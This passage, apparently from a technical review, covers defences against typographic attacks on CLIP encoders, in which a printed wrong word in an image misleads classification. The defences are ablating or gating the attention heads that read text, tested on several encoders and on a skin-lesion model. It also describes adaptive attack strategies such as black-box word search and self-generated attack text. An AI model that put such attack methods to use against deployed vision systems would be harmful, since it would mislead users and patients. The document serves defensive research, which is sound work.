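For example, if the variances are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, two directions cover 90% of the total and three cover 96%, so *k* is 3. In ViT-B, *k* tended to rise after attention and fall after the feed-forward network, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. The researchers infer that the feed-forward networks compress or discard information, though those in layers 9 and 11 do not fit the pattern.

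Based on this evidence, they searched only the attention heads. A stronger reason to do so is that, in this architecture, only attention can carry information from the patches to the class token.

A probe can tell a hundred class names apart by spelling alone. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, found that when vision-language models process text in images, clear differences in meaning emerge only in the final block. They attribute most of the improvement in the later layers to better discrimination of spelling. The probe result is compatible with these findings if the heads in the second half of the network supply the spelling and the encoder connects it with a meaning only at the end.

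### The Typographic Attention Score

To find candidate heads, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention falls on text. They adapted the measure from work on detecting malicious instructions in the input of language models. For one head and one image *x*, let *a*ₜ(*x*) be the weight that the class token gives to patch *t*, and let *M* be the set of patches that cover the text. The Typographic Attention Score of head *i* in layer *l* is

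$$T_{i,l}=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in M}a_t(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}a_t(x)}$$

where *n* is the number of patches and *D* the set of test images. Each image adds the share of the head's patch attention that falls on the text, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to a patch with a word and 0.2 to the only other patch. The share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The weight on the class token itself doesn't count.

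The calculation requires knowing which patches contain the text. The researchers therefore took 10,000 Unsplash photographs that contained very little writing and printed text at the bottom centre of each, in the two lowest rows of patches. In a grid with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would give these two rows a share of about 0.14.

In ViT-B, most heads showed no bias toward the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy rose steeply only after the layers with these heads. High scores similarly corresponded to rising probe accuracy in the larger encoders.

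A high score does not prove that a head contributes to the attack. Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of any picture would also score well. So would a head that puts 99% of its weight on the class token and 1% on the text, even though it copies almost nothing from the patches. The method therefore uses the score only to choose the order in which it tests the heads.

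### What the ablation removes

In an ordinary layer, every head *i* adds an output *r*ᵢ to the class token's residual stream *z*. Ablation leaves out the heads in a chosen set *C*, which the paper calls a typographic circuit:

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+\sum_{i\notin C}r_i$$

This applies only to the class token. The same heads still update the patch tokens, which limits the protection for language models that receive those tokens.

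The edit happens while the encoder runs, so later layers receive a class token without the removed outputs. Its effect therefore includes some of the indirect effects that Gandelsman and colleagues' sum could not capture. For example, if one head changes the class token in a way that helps a later head find the letters, removing the first head also weakens the second.

The heads stay off for every image, even those without text. This also removes anything else they contribute, including the part of their output that is the same for all images. Anyone using the method therefore has to measure how much it harms ordinary recognition.

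### Adding heads one at a time

The search starts with an empty circuit and tries the heads in order of score, highest first. It adds each head provisionally and measures accuracy on clean and attacked images. If accuracy on attacked images does not improve, the search skips the head. If it does improve, the head stays in the circuit as long as the total loss in clean accuracy, compared with the original encoder, is below a tolerance ε. If the loss is ε or more, the search ends.

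In a hypothetical example, the unedited encoder scores 80.0% on clean images and 50.0% on attacked ones, and ε is one percentage point.

| Candidate | Attacked images | Clean images | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 58.0% | 79.9% | Add |
| Head 2 | 57.5% | 79.9% | Skip, because attacked accuracy fell |
| Head 3 | 61.0% | 79.4% | Add |
| Head 4 | 62.0% | 78.9% | Stop, because the clean loss is 1.1 points |

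The final circuit contains heads 1 and 3. The search also ends after ten skips in a row. Hufe and colleagues used this limit and a tolerance of one point for all five encoders. They used the ImageNet-100 training photographs as the clean images and attacked copies of those photographs as the attacked images.

This is a greedy search, which accepts each improvement it finds and never revises a decision. It can miss two heads that help only when both are off, because it skips the first before trying the second. It also stops at the first head whose removal lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much, even if removing a later one would have helped without lowering it. Testing every possible set is infeasible, since even the 144 heads of ViT-B allow about 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

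Testing a head on attacked images with randomly placed words helps correct the score's weaknesses. Switching off a head that merely attends mostly to the bottom of the picture is unlikely to improve results on these images, so the search will probably skip it.

The method runs the encoder repeatedly and needs no gradients. On one H200 data-centre graphics processor, the search took about an hour for ViT-B and six to seven hours each for ViT-L and ViT-H. The researchers report that a much smaller random sample of the images produced nearly the same circuits. All five encoders, including those with over a billion parameters, fitted on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The finished encoder is no slower than the original. The search still requires labelled photographs because it measures accuracy at every step.

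### Results for five encoders

The table shows the size of each circuit and its effect on ImageNet-100.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Clean images | With a printed wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% |
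| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% |

By these counts, the circuits contain between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. Some of the totals look wrong because they correspond to 12 heads per layer at every model size. ViT-B does have 12, but OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, or 384 in all, which would make its circuit 7.6% of the heads. If the search also covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the heads in ViT-L.

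A printed word lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 points before the ablation, depending on the encoder, and by 6 to 14 points after it. ViT-G improved the most, by 22 points, but the word still lowered its accuracy more than any other encoder's. Other components evidently still carry some of the word's influence, most of all in ViT-G.

The next table shows accuracy after the ablation, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The first three columns show results on photographs with real labels. Food-101 covers 101 kinds of dishes, and Aircraft covers 100 aeroplane variants.

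| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Food-101, printed word | Food-101, clean | Aircraft, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.5) | 78.3% (+22.6) | 85.0% (−1.0) | 27.7% (−0.1) |
| ViT-L | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.5) | 82.2% (+26.6) | 89.3% (−1.2) | 34.6% (−1.7) |
| ViT-H | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) | 83.0% (+28.7) | 92.3% (−0.2) | 44.0% (+0.1) |
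| ViT-G | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) | 73.1% (+20.2) | 91.5% (−0.7) | 44.1% (−0.3) |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) | 84.7% (+26.0) | 92.6% (−0.4) | 50.5% (−0.4) |

The search used only printed words on ImageNet photographs, but switching off the heads it selected also helped with handwriting and with photos of dishes not in ImageNet-100. In four of the five encoders, the gain on Food-101 was at least as large as on ImageNet-100. PAINT had lost about half of its benefit between printed words and real labels. A plausible reason for the better transfer is that the search can only switch whole heads on or off, which leaves little room to adapt to three typefaces.

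The gains on the small Disentangling set vary the most, from 9 to 31 points. On the larger RTA-100, all five gains are between 12 and 17 points.

Aircraft was harder to protect. On images with a printed word, accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 16.2% in ViT-B and from 25.3% to 41.6% in ViT-bigG, probably because the classes are so similar that the object can outscore the word by only a small margin.

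The largest loss of accuracy on clean images was also on Aircraft, at 1.74 points in ViT-L, followed by 1.17 points on Food-101 in the same encoder. Both exceed the one-point tolerance, which the search enforced only on ImageNet-100. PAINT's losses were likewise larger on other datasets than on ImageNet, so checking ImageNet alone would have missed them. The clean tests did not include satellite images.

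The ablated encoders lose little accuracy on clean images, but they read photographed words much worse, so the heads were useful. Hufe and colleagues recommend these encoders only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading text.

### Moving attention onto the class token

In the ablation, switching off the chosen heads improved accuracy under attack. A second experiment tested whether these heads reduce accuracy by copying information from the patches.

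The weights in an attention head always add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. Many transformers therefore place the unneeded weight on one particular token, called an attention sink. In the circuit's heads, the class token served as its own sink, and the weight it received depended on whether the image contained text. Even in photographs without added words, a head's attention fell into two clusters, and manual inspection linked the higher one to pictures that happened to contain writing.

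Hufe and colleagues then set the weight on the class token by hand. If α is the new weight and *a* the original list of weights on the patches, the new pattern is

$$\Big[\;\alpha,\;\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a}{\sum_t a_t}\;\Big]$$

The patches share the remaining weight in their old proportions. In the example from above, the class token had a weight of 0.2 and the patches had 0.6 and 0.2. For α = 0.9, the patches have to share 0.1:

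$$0.1\times\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.075,\qquad 0.1\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.025$$

The patch with the word still gets three times the weight of the other patch, but the head now copies only an eighth as much from it as before. If α were 0, the patch with the word would get a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the head would copy more from the word than it did originally.

The researchers applied this to all the heads in the circuit, with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and recorded the probabilities of the object and the printed word on attacked ImageNet-100 images. Higher values of α made the attack weaker and lower values made it stronger. (One figure caption in the paper states the direction the wrong way round.)

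This is better evidence about the mechanism than the probes or the attention scores, which show only correlations. The researchers changed one quantity, the balance of attention between the class token and the patches, and the attack's strength changed with it. The result also makes it unlikely that the ablation works merely by disturbing the encoder in general, since that would not explain why the word gains influence when the same heads attend more to the patches.

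At α = 1, the heads in the circuit can no longer copy anything directly from the patches, but every other head still can, so the experiment does not show that the circuit is the only route.

### Wrong labels on pictures of skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a skin lesion classifier that other researchers had built from OpenCLIP's ViT-L. They printed misleading labels on images from four collections. Such a label can make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign.

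They ranked the heads with the same Unsplash procedure as before. For the search, they replaced ImageNet-100 with ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images that the model had to sort into benign and malignant. HAM10k requires a choice among seven diagnoses, and BCN20k among eight.

| Collection | Clean images | With a misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% → 77.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% |
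| Melanoma | 84.1% → 84.4% | 62.1% → 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% → 32.5% | 19.7% → 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% → 40.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

The attack lowered accuracy by about 22 points on Melanoma, and the ablation restored 19 of them. On HAM10k, the ablation restored fewer than a third of the lost points. Accuracy on unattacked images changed little on three datasets and rose by 4.5 points on HAM10k, perhaps because the heads had been adding irrelevant information when images contained no text.

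These results show that the heads are still important after further training on medical images, and that the search works with a different kind of photograph. They are weaker evidence about the danger to patients. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, and a model that is right about a third of the time on HAM10k is little use for diagnosis even without an attack. The test sets may also overlap, because the paper cites the publications behind HAM10k and BCN20k as sources of ISIC2019. Some test images may therefore have helped to select the heads, though with coarser labels.

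The researchers also compared WhyLesionCLIP with WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays. Printed words were easier to decode from the X-ray model's class token, according to the paper's text, although a heading in the figure gives the opposite result. X-rays often contain printed markers such as "R", and the researchers suggest that a model's vulnerability depends on how much text its training images contained. The probes support this only indirectly, since a word can be easy to decode without influencing the diagnosis much.

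### Attacks that adapt to the defence

None of these tests used attack words chosen to defeat the ablated encoder. A real attacker may know about the defence and look for a word that still works. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually test defences against such adaptive attacks, but they argue that doing so here is "not feasible" because typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable".

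The argument refers to the usual way of making an adversarial image. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, changes all the pixels slightly in the most harmful direction, and repeats. An attacker choosing between words can't take such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between "pen" and "shark".

An attacker can run a black-box search, which uses only the model's outputs, by trying many words and keeping the one that works best. Trying 100 words in 3 typefaces and 9 positions gives 2,700 versions of each photograph. For 37 photographs, that takes about 100,000 runs of the encoder, roughly as many as Dyslexify needs to test a single head on the clean training photographs of ImageNet-100.

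Even a simple search could change the results considerably. Suppose that each word has a 10% chance of fooling the encoder on a given photograph. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 20 words succeeds would be

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The true figure would be lower because the chances are not independent, since a photograph that resists one word will often resist others. But an attacker who can choose among 20 words will still do better than one who has to use the first word.

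There is good evidence that the choice of word matters for ordinary encoders. Goh and colleagues searched for effective texts in 2021. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) used the similarity between text and image to assign attack words to ImageNet photographs. This raised the success rate on CLIP by 21% over random assignment, even though no word could appear twice in a set of images. Similarities calculated with CLIP also helped them attack InstructBLIP, a large vision-language model, so an attacker may not need access to the target to find good words.

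In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) used the attacked model to generate the misleading text. This was more effective against large vision-language models than choosing a class name at random, as earlier work on CLIP had done. Some of the attacks also worked on models other than the one that generated them.

A search can also vary the appearance of text. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added small accents and other marks to letters and used a genetic algorithm to find combinations that fooled models reading the rendered text. The algorithm tests a group of candidates, keeps the most successful, and varies them to produce the next group. It required no derivatives and worked against commercial models from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google. Those models process text as their main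 task, so the results don't transfer directly to CLIP, but they show that a search can optimise rendered text.

*QuISE* used 600 attacked images with questions and changed either the look of the added text, for example by blurring or rotating it, or its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object". Meaning was the main factor in whether two large vision-language models gave wrong answers, which suggests that a search should start with the words. Fonts and positions may matter more once some heads are off, however, because the remaining heads may pick up certain sizes or places better than others.

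Hufe and colleagues warn that attackers could craft images that make the circuit's heads attend more to the patches. This attack would target encoders without the defence, since the ablated heads no longer write to the class token. The warning assumes that an attacker can optimise an image against particular heads, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adaptive attacks are infeasible. Against the defended encoder, an attacker would instead look for text that reaches the class token through the heads still switched on. A printed word still lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 6 to 14 points, which shows that such routes exist.

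## 2026: Finding the reading heads without labels and muting them only when they fire

Dyslexify's search takes hours and needs labelled photographs, and the heads it selects stay off for every image. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia replaced the search with a score that takes under a minute to calculate from unlabelled photographs. They presented it at the computer-vision conference ECCV. In November, they calculated the score from trained features instead of random directions, added a second score, and introduced a gate that mutes a head only when its output is unusually large.

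Both methods examine only the last fifth of the encoder's layers. They mute a head by making the class token attend only to itself, which was the strongest setting in Hufe and colleagues' second experiment.

### How much a patch contributes to a head's output

Dyslexify ranks heads by the share of attention that falls on text. But a head can attend to a word without copying anything that distinguishes the word from the rest of the picture, so the July method combines the attention a patch receives with the content the head would copy from it.

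For one head, let *a*ⱼ be the class token's attention weight on token *j*, and let *c*ⱼ be the vector that the head copies from that token. The head's output is the weighted average *o* = Σ *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ. Now pick a direction *d* in the space of these vectors. The amount of *d* in one token, and in the head's output, is

$$g_j=c_j\cdot d,\qquad F=o\cdot d=\sum_j a_j g_j$$

The attention weights come from raw scores *s*ⱼ through the softmax function. Raising one score increases that token's weight and takes the difference from all the others in proportion to their weights:

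$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j}=a_j(1-a_j),\qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j}=-a_j a_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

The attribution of token *j* is the rate at which *F* grows when the head attends to it a little more:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j(1-a_j)g_j-\sum_{k\neq j}a_j a_k g_k=a_j\,(g_j-F)$$

A token's attribution is its attention weight times the difference between its value and the head's average, *F*. In the earlier example, the class token's attention weights were 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on a patch with a word and 0.2 on another patch. If their values along *d* are 0, 1 and 0.5, then *F* is 0.7. The word's attribution is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the other patch's is −0.04 and the class token's is −0.14. If all three tokens had the same value, every attribution would be zero, although the word would still receive three quarters of the attention on the patches.

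To turn this into a score for text, a program prints random words along one edge of each photograph in various fonts and colours. It knows which patches contain the print, so nobody has to label anything. Let *T* be the average attribution of the text patches and *R* the average for the other patches, counting negative values as zero and leaving out the class token. The normalised Text Attribution Score is

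$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{T}{T+R}$$

If *T* is 0.018 and *R* is 0.002, the score is 0.9. A score of 0.5 means text and other patches contribute equally on average, however many patches the text covers. In one of the paper's illustrations, the attribution for a direction with a score of 0.898 is concentrated on the letters.

Because the score is a ratio, it shows where a head's information comes from but not how much of it reaches the class token. Dyslexify's score has the same limitation, but Dyslexify's search then tests each head's effect on accuracy.

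### Why random directions can find text

The July method draws random directions in a head's output because the direction that represents text isn't known in advance. It draws 16 per dimension, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder could learn the direction instead.

Liu and colleagues justify this by splitting a patch's content into a text part and everything else:

$$c_j=\alpha_j t+\xi_j$$

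Here *t* is the unknown text direction, with length 1, αⱼ is the amount of text, and ξⱼ is perpendicular to *t*. Projecting onto a random direction *d* gives a text part, αⱼ(*t* · *d*), and an unrelated part, ξⱼ · *d*. The direction *d* is useful if the text part in every text patch exceeds the unrelated part in any patch.

If *n* is the number of dimensions and the entries of *d* are normally distributed with variance 1/*n*, both parts shrink in proportion to √*n*. With *N* patches, the unrelated part is very unlikely to exceed ‖ξ‖√(4 ln *N*/*n*) anywhere, where ‖ξ‖ is the greatest length of ξⱼ. Let α be the smallest amount of text in any text patch. Without any safety margin, the chance that one direction is useful is then

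$$p=P\!\left(Z>2\sqrt{\ln N}\;\frac{\|\xi\|}{\alpha}\right)$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. To find at least one useful direction with probability *q*, the method needs

$$K\geq\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

*p* no longer depends on the number of dimensions, so a small space helps only because it contains less unrelated information. A single head carries only part of what the residual stream holds, so text can make up a larger share of it.

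With 196 patches, 2√(ln *N*) is about 4.6. If the unrelated part is half as long as the text part, about 1% of random directions are useful, and 425 draws give a 99% chance of finding one. If the two parts are equally long, the same chance takes about two million draws. The 1,024 draws per head are more than enough in the first case but far too few in the second. The paper doesn't report measured lengths, so it is unclear which case is closer to a real head.

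The argument also promises only that one good direction will be among the draws, whereas a head's score is the mean over all of them, good and bad. That mean is close to something much simpler. The average positive part of a normal variable is proportional to its standard deviation, so a patch's positive attribution, averaged over random directions, is proportional to

$$a_j\,\|c_j-o\|$$

This is the patch's attention weight times the distance between its content and the head's output. The match is only approximate because the method averages the ratios for each direction rather than the attributions themselves. The mean score therefore doesn't depend on drawing the right direction by chance, but it also isn't specific to letters, since a head will score highly if it attends to the printed edge and the content there is unusual in any way.

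### Results of the July method

The method selects a head if its score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean. Scoring 1,280 photographs took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG on one A100 graphics processor.

The table shows accuracy before and after muting, except in the second column, which shows the attack success rate. For the third column, Liu and colleagues used the image-editing model Qwen-Image-Edit to add wrong class names to 5,000 ImageNet-100 photographs as neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved plates, sculpted lettering or watermarks.

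| Encoder | RTA-100, object | RTA-100, written word | Edited-in text, object | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.3% → 68.7% | 30.8% → 12.6% | 54.6% → 74.2% | 74.8% → 74.2% |
| ViT-L | 54.6% → 68.9% | 39.0% → 21.2% | 58.2% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 79.8% |
| ViT-H | 53.4% → 76.2% | 42.0% → 14.4% | 56.6% → 79.1% | 83.8% → 82.9% |
| ViT-G | 50.3% → 68.8% | 45.8% → 23.4% | 57.0% → 76.4% | 83.8% → 83.3% |
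| ViT-bigG | 61.0% → 75.7% | 32.5% → 15.3% | 62.3% → 80.6% | 85.3% → 84.6% |

On RTA-100, attack success fell by more than object accuracy rose in all five encoders. The gap ranged from 2.5 points in ViT-bigG to almost six in ViT-B, so the models stopped labeling some photographs with the written word but still labeled them incorrectly.

In ViT-H, lowering the threshold from one standard deviation to 0.5 made little difference to accuracy, but raising it to 2 evidently left too few heads selected. Thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, with object accuracies on RTA-100 of 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5%.

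Repeating the random draws with four seeds changed the results on RTA-100 by only a few tenths of a point. Results on the small sets varied more. ViT-bigG scored 79.6% on PAINT in the main results, but its mean over four seeds was 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

The two papers give different starting accuracies for the same unedited encoders on the small sets. On Disentangling, ViT-B scores 52.2% in July and 46.2% in November. These percentages correspond to 94 of 180 photographs and 74 of 160, although both papers list 171 photographs in the set. On PAINT, the July figures fit a set of 103 photographs and the November figures fit a set of 110. RTA-100 is a safer basis for comparing the two methods because its starting accuracies agree to within 0.1 points.

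### A separate dictionary for each head

In November, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a sparse transcoder on each of the late layers, using unlabelled ImageNet photographs. It has a separate encoder for every head and one decoder for the whole layer:

$$f=\text{TopK}\big(W_1h_1,\;W_2h_2,\;\dots\big),\qquad \hat r=Df+b$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the output of head *i* (the encoder's constant offsets are omitted). TopK keeps the 128 largest activations. The decoder *D* and the constant vector *b* predict what the layer's heads together add to the residual stream. A 64-dimensional head gets 1,024 features, each of which depends only on that head. An ordinary dictionary for the layer takes all heads as input, so one of its features can combine a shape from one head with letters from another.

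The Text Attribution Score works as before, but uses the feature's encoder vector instead of the random direction *d*. A head's score is the mean of its features' scores. In ViT-B, a feature in head 7 of layer 10 scores 0.92 and responds to printed text in otherwise unrelated pictures, while a feature in head 4 of the same layer scores 0.07 and responds to one kind of object.

Individual heads respond more strongly to some words than to others. The model had to recognise a boar beside a neon sign reading "cauliflower" in one test picture and a melon with a note reading "pot" in another. Head 7 of layer 10 responded to "cauliflower" but not to "pot", while head 11 of layer 11 responded to "pot" but only to part of "cauliflower". A score based on one or two words could easily miss a reading head.

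### The Clarity Score

The second score needs no added text. It comes from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, who described each component of a network by the images that activate it most, and used CLIP to compare those images. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are CLIP's vectors for the images that activate a feature, its Clarity Score is their average similarity over all pairs:

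$$\text{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

Suppose a feature responds most to three photographs of Siamese cats, with similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Its Clarity Score is 0.75. Another feature responds most to a bottle label, a book cover and a lettered van, with similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and scores 0.25. In ViT-B, the real feature in head 4 scores 0.70 and the one in head 7 scores 0.23.

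SemanticLens uses clarity to judge whether a component is interpretable. Liu and colleagues use low clarity as a sign that a component reads text, since text appears on many different things. This sign is indirect, because a feature could also score low if it responds to a colour or texture found on unrelated objects, or if it has no consistent meaning.

A head qualifies if its mean Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below its layer's average. In a layer with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the cutoff is 0.42. For the Text Attribution Score, the cutoff is above the layer's average, and the researchers used a small set of attacked images to choose how many standard deviations above. Both cutoffs are relative to the layer, so they will usually select some heads even in a layer where none reads much.

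The two scores agree in that heads with lower clarity tended to have higher text attribution, in all 29 late layers across the five encoders. Retraining the ViT-B dictionaries with new random seeds barely changed the heads' ranking by Clarity Score (correlations of at least 0.989).

### Muting a head only when its output is large

With static muting, the selected heads stay off for every image. The gated version first measures how much a head is about to add to the class token. If *o*ᵢ is the head's output and *P*ᵢ the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, this amount is the length

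$$\varphi_i(x)=\|P_i\,o_i(x)\|$$

The researchers measured the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of this length on clean photographs. At test time, the gate mutes the head for image *x* only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta$$

If a head's mean is 2.0, its standard deviation is 0.4 and θ is 1.5, the gate mutes the head when the length exceeds 2.6 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The transcoder is not used at this stage, so the gate adds only a small calculation per selected head.

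The next table shows object accuracy averaged over the five encoders.

| Heads chosen by | Muting | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited-in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Clarity Score | Static | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score | Gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution | Static | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
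| Text attribution | Gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling with heads chosen by the Clarity Score. That is 75 more correct answers out of 160, on a set with eight attack words. The gain on RTA-100 with the same selection was 21.8 points.

Gating gives higher clean accuracy than static muting but less protection on every set, and how favorable this trade-off is depends on the encoder. The table below shows the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, first for static muting and then for gated muting, with the chosen θ.

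| Encoder | Clarity Score | θ | Text attribution | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −0.4 → −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 → −0.3 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L | −0.3 → −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 → −0.1 | 1.0 |
| ViT-H | −0.5 → +0.1 | 1.0 | −0.4 → −0.2 | 0.5 |
| ViT-G | −0.8 → −0.1 | 0.25 | −0.5 → −0.5 | 0.25 |
| ViT-bigG | −3.3 → −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.7 → −0.4 | 0.25 |

ViT-bigG is the one case with a serious loss. Static muting of the heads chosen by the Clarity Score costs 3.3 points, and the gate reduces this to 0.4. The abstract puts the cost of the intervention at "up to 1%", which is true of the average over the five encoders but not of this one. (The main text gives the loss as 2.9 points, the figure for the half of the clean images that the researchers had not used for calibration.)

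The gate also reduced ViT-bigG's accuracy under attack, from 74.7% to 70.6% on RTA-100 and from 83.1% to 74.4% on Disentangling. It raised accuracy on the edited-in text from 75.2% to 76.9%, perhaps because some of the muted heads were helping to recognise the objects. Choosing the heads by text attribution avoids most of the damage without a gate. Static muting then lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and leaves 75.8% on RTA-100. The gate therefore mainly compensates for a poor selection of heads in one encoder. In the other cases, it could recover less than a point of clean accuracy.

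The length of a head's output does not indicate its content, so a picture with no text can trigger the gate, and an attacker might find text that changes the output's direction without making it much longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

### How far the method does without labels

The title of the November paper describes its method of locating heads as "label-free", which is accurate for the Clarity Score. Training the transcoder, scoring the features and applying the cutoff require only photographs, and as few as one or two thousand give nearly the same ranking as 50,000. Text attribution also scores the heads without object labels, but choosing its cutoff by accuracy on attacked images requires them. Users of the July method can avoid needing labels by keeping the default cutoff.

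Choosing the gate's θ requires attacked images labelled with the correct object. For each encoder and each selection, the researchers tried seven values of θ from 0.25 to 3 and kept the one with the highest object accuracy on half of the images with edited-in text. Only the mean and standard deviation come from unlabelled photographs.

This way of choosing θ also takes no account of clean accuracy. A low threshold mutes the heads more often, which generally helps under attack, so the choice tends towards low values. In four of the ten cases it fell on 0.25, the lowest value on offer. If a head's output lengths on clean images were normally distributed, the share above this threshold would be

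$$P(Z>0.25)\approx 0.40$$

so the gate would mute the head on about 40% of ordinary photographs. The share falls to 16% at θ = 1 and 7% at θ = 1.5. The real distribution may be skewed, but the statement in the paper's appendix that clean images "rarely trigger the gate" is hard to square with a threshold of 0.25. With several selected heads, the chance that at least one is off is higher still. For five independent heads it would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

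Clean accuracy still changed by only 0.1 to 0.5 points at this threshold, because even static muting of the same heads had lowered it by less than a point. Someone without labelled attacks could instead set θ by how often the gate may mute a head on clean images. Under a normal distribution, a rate of 5% corresponds to a threshold of about 1.64. The ViT-bigG result at 1.5 suggests that a threshold near this value can still protect well, although 1.5 was chosen with labels.

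### Random heads as a control

Muting any late head might weaken an attack, so the researchers compared the heads chosen by the Clarity Score with twenty random sets of the same size from the same layers. The table shows changes from static muting, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Clarity Score, attacked | Random, attacked (mean) | Random, attacked (best) | Random, clean (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
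| ViT-B | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-G | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −8.9 |

The selection beat all twenty random sets on each of the five encoders, though only by 0.2 points on ViT-bigG. Another random set would do this on a given encoder about once in 21 tries, so doing it on all five is good evidence that the score identifies relevant heads. The narrow margin on ViT-bigG again suggests that the Clarity Score was a poor way to choose heads there. Text attribution gained 18.0 points on the same images.

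Muting random heads also reduced clean accuracy far more. One random set lowered it by 62 points in ViT-B, so some late heads are essential for recognising objects. Selecting heads with either score avoided these.

### Whether the trained dictionary is needed

A harder test of the November method is whether simpler scoring methods would choose the same heads. Liu and colleagues muted each late head on its own and ranked the heads by how much object accuracy recovered. They then measured how well each method's ranking correlated with this one, where 1 is a perfect match. For some methods, they also muted the chosen heads together. Each cell gives ViT-B first and ViT-H second.

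| Score and source | Correlation with measured effect | Gain from muting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, dictionary per head | 0.57 / 0.35 | +12.5 / +15.3 |
| Text attribution, ordinary dictionary | 0.58 / 0.34 | +14.4 / +17.6 |
| Attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 / 0.40 | – |
| Clarity Score, dictionary per head | 0.71 / 0.40 | +19.1 / +14.9 |
| Clarity Score, ordinary dictionary | 0.49 / 0.12 | – |

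The ordinary dictionary had the same number of features and the same training as the separate per-head dictionaries. With text attribution, it ranked the heads about as well as they did, and its selection gained about two points more. Calculating attribution directly, without a dictionary, ranked the heads better than either. The per-head dictionaries also reproduced the layer's output less accurately, with error 17 to 23% higher by the paper's figures.

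In the two papers' main results, the July method averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 with random directions, and the November version of text attribution averaged 70.8% with trained features. Training the transcoder brought no visible improvement on this score.

The Clarity Score depends on the separate dictionaries because it requires features that each belong to a head and whose top images can be compared. In the ordinary dictionary, the head that contributed most to a feature typically supplied only 10 to 14% of it, compared with 6 to 8% by chance, so assigning the feature to that head was close to arbitrary.

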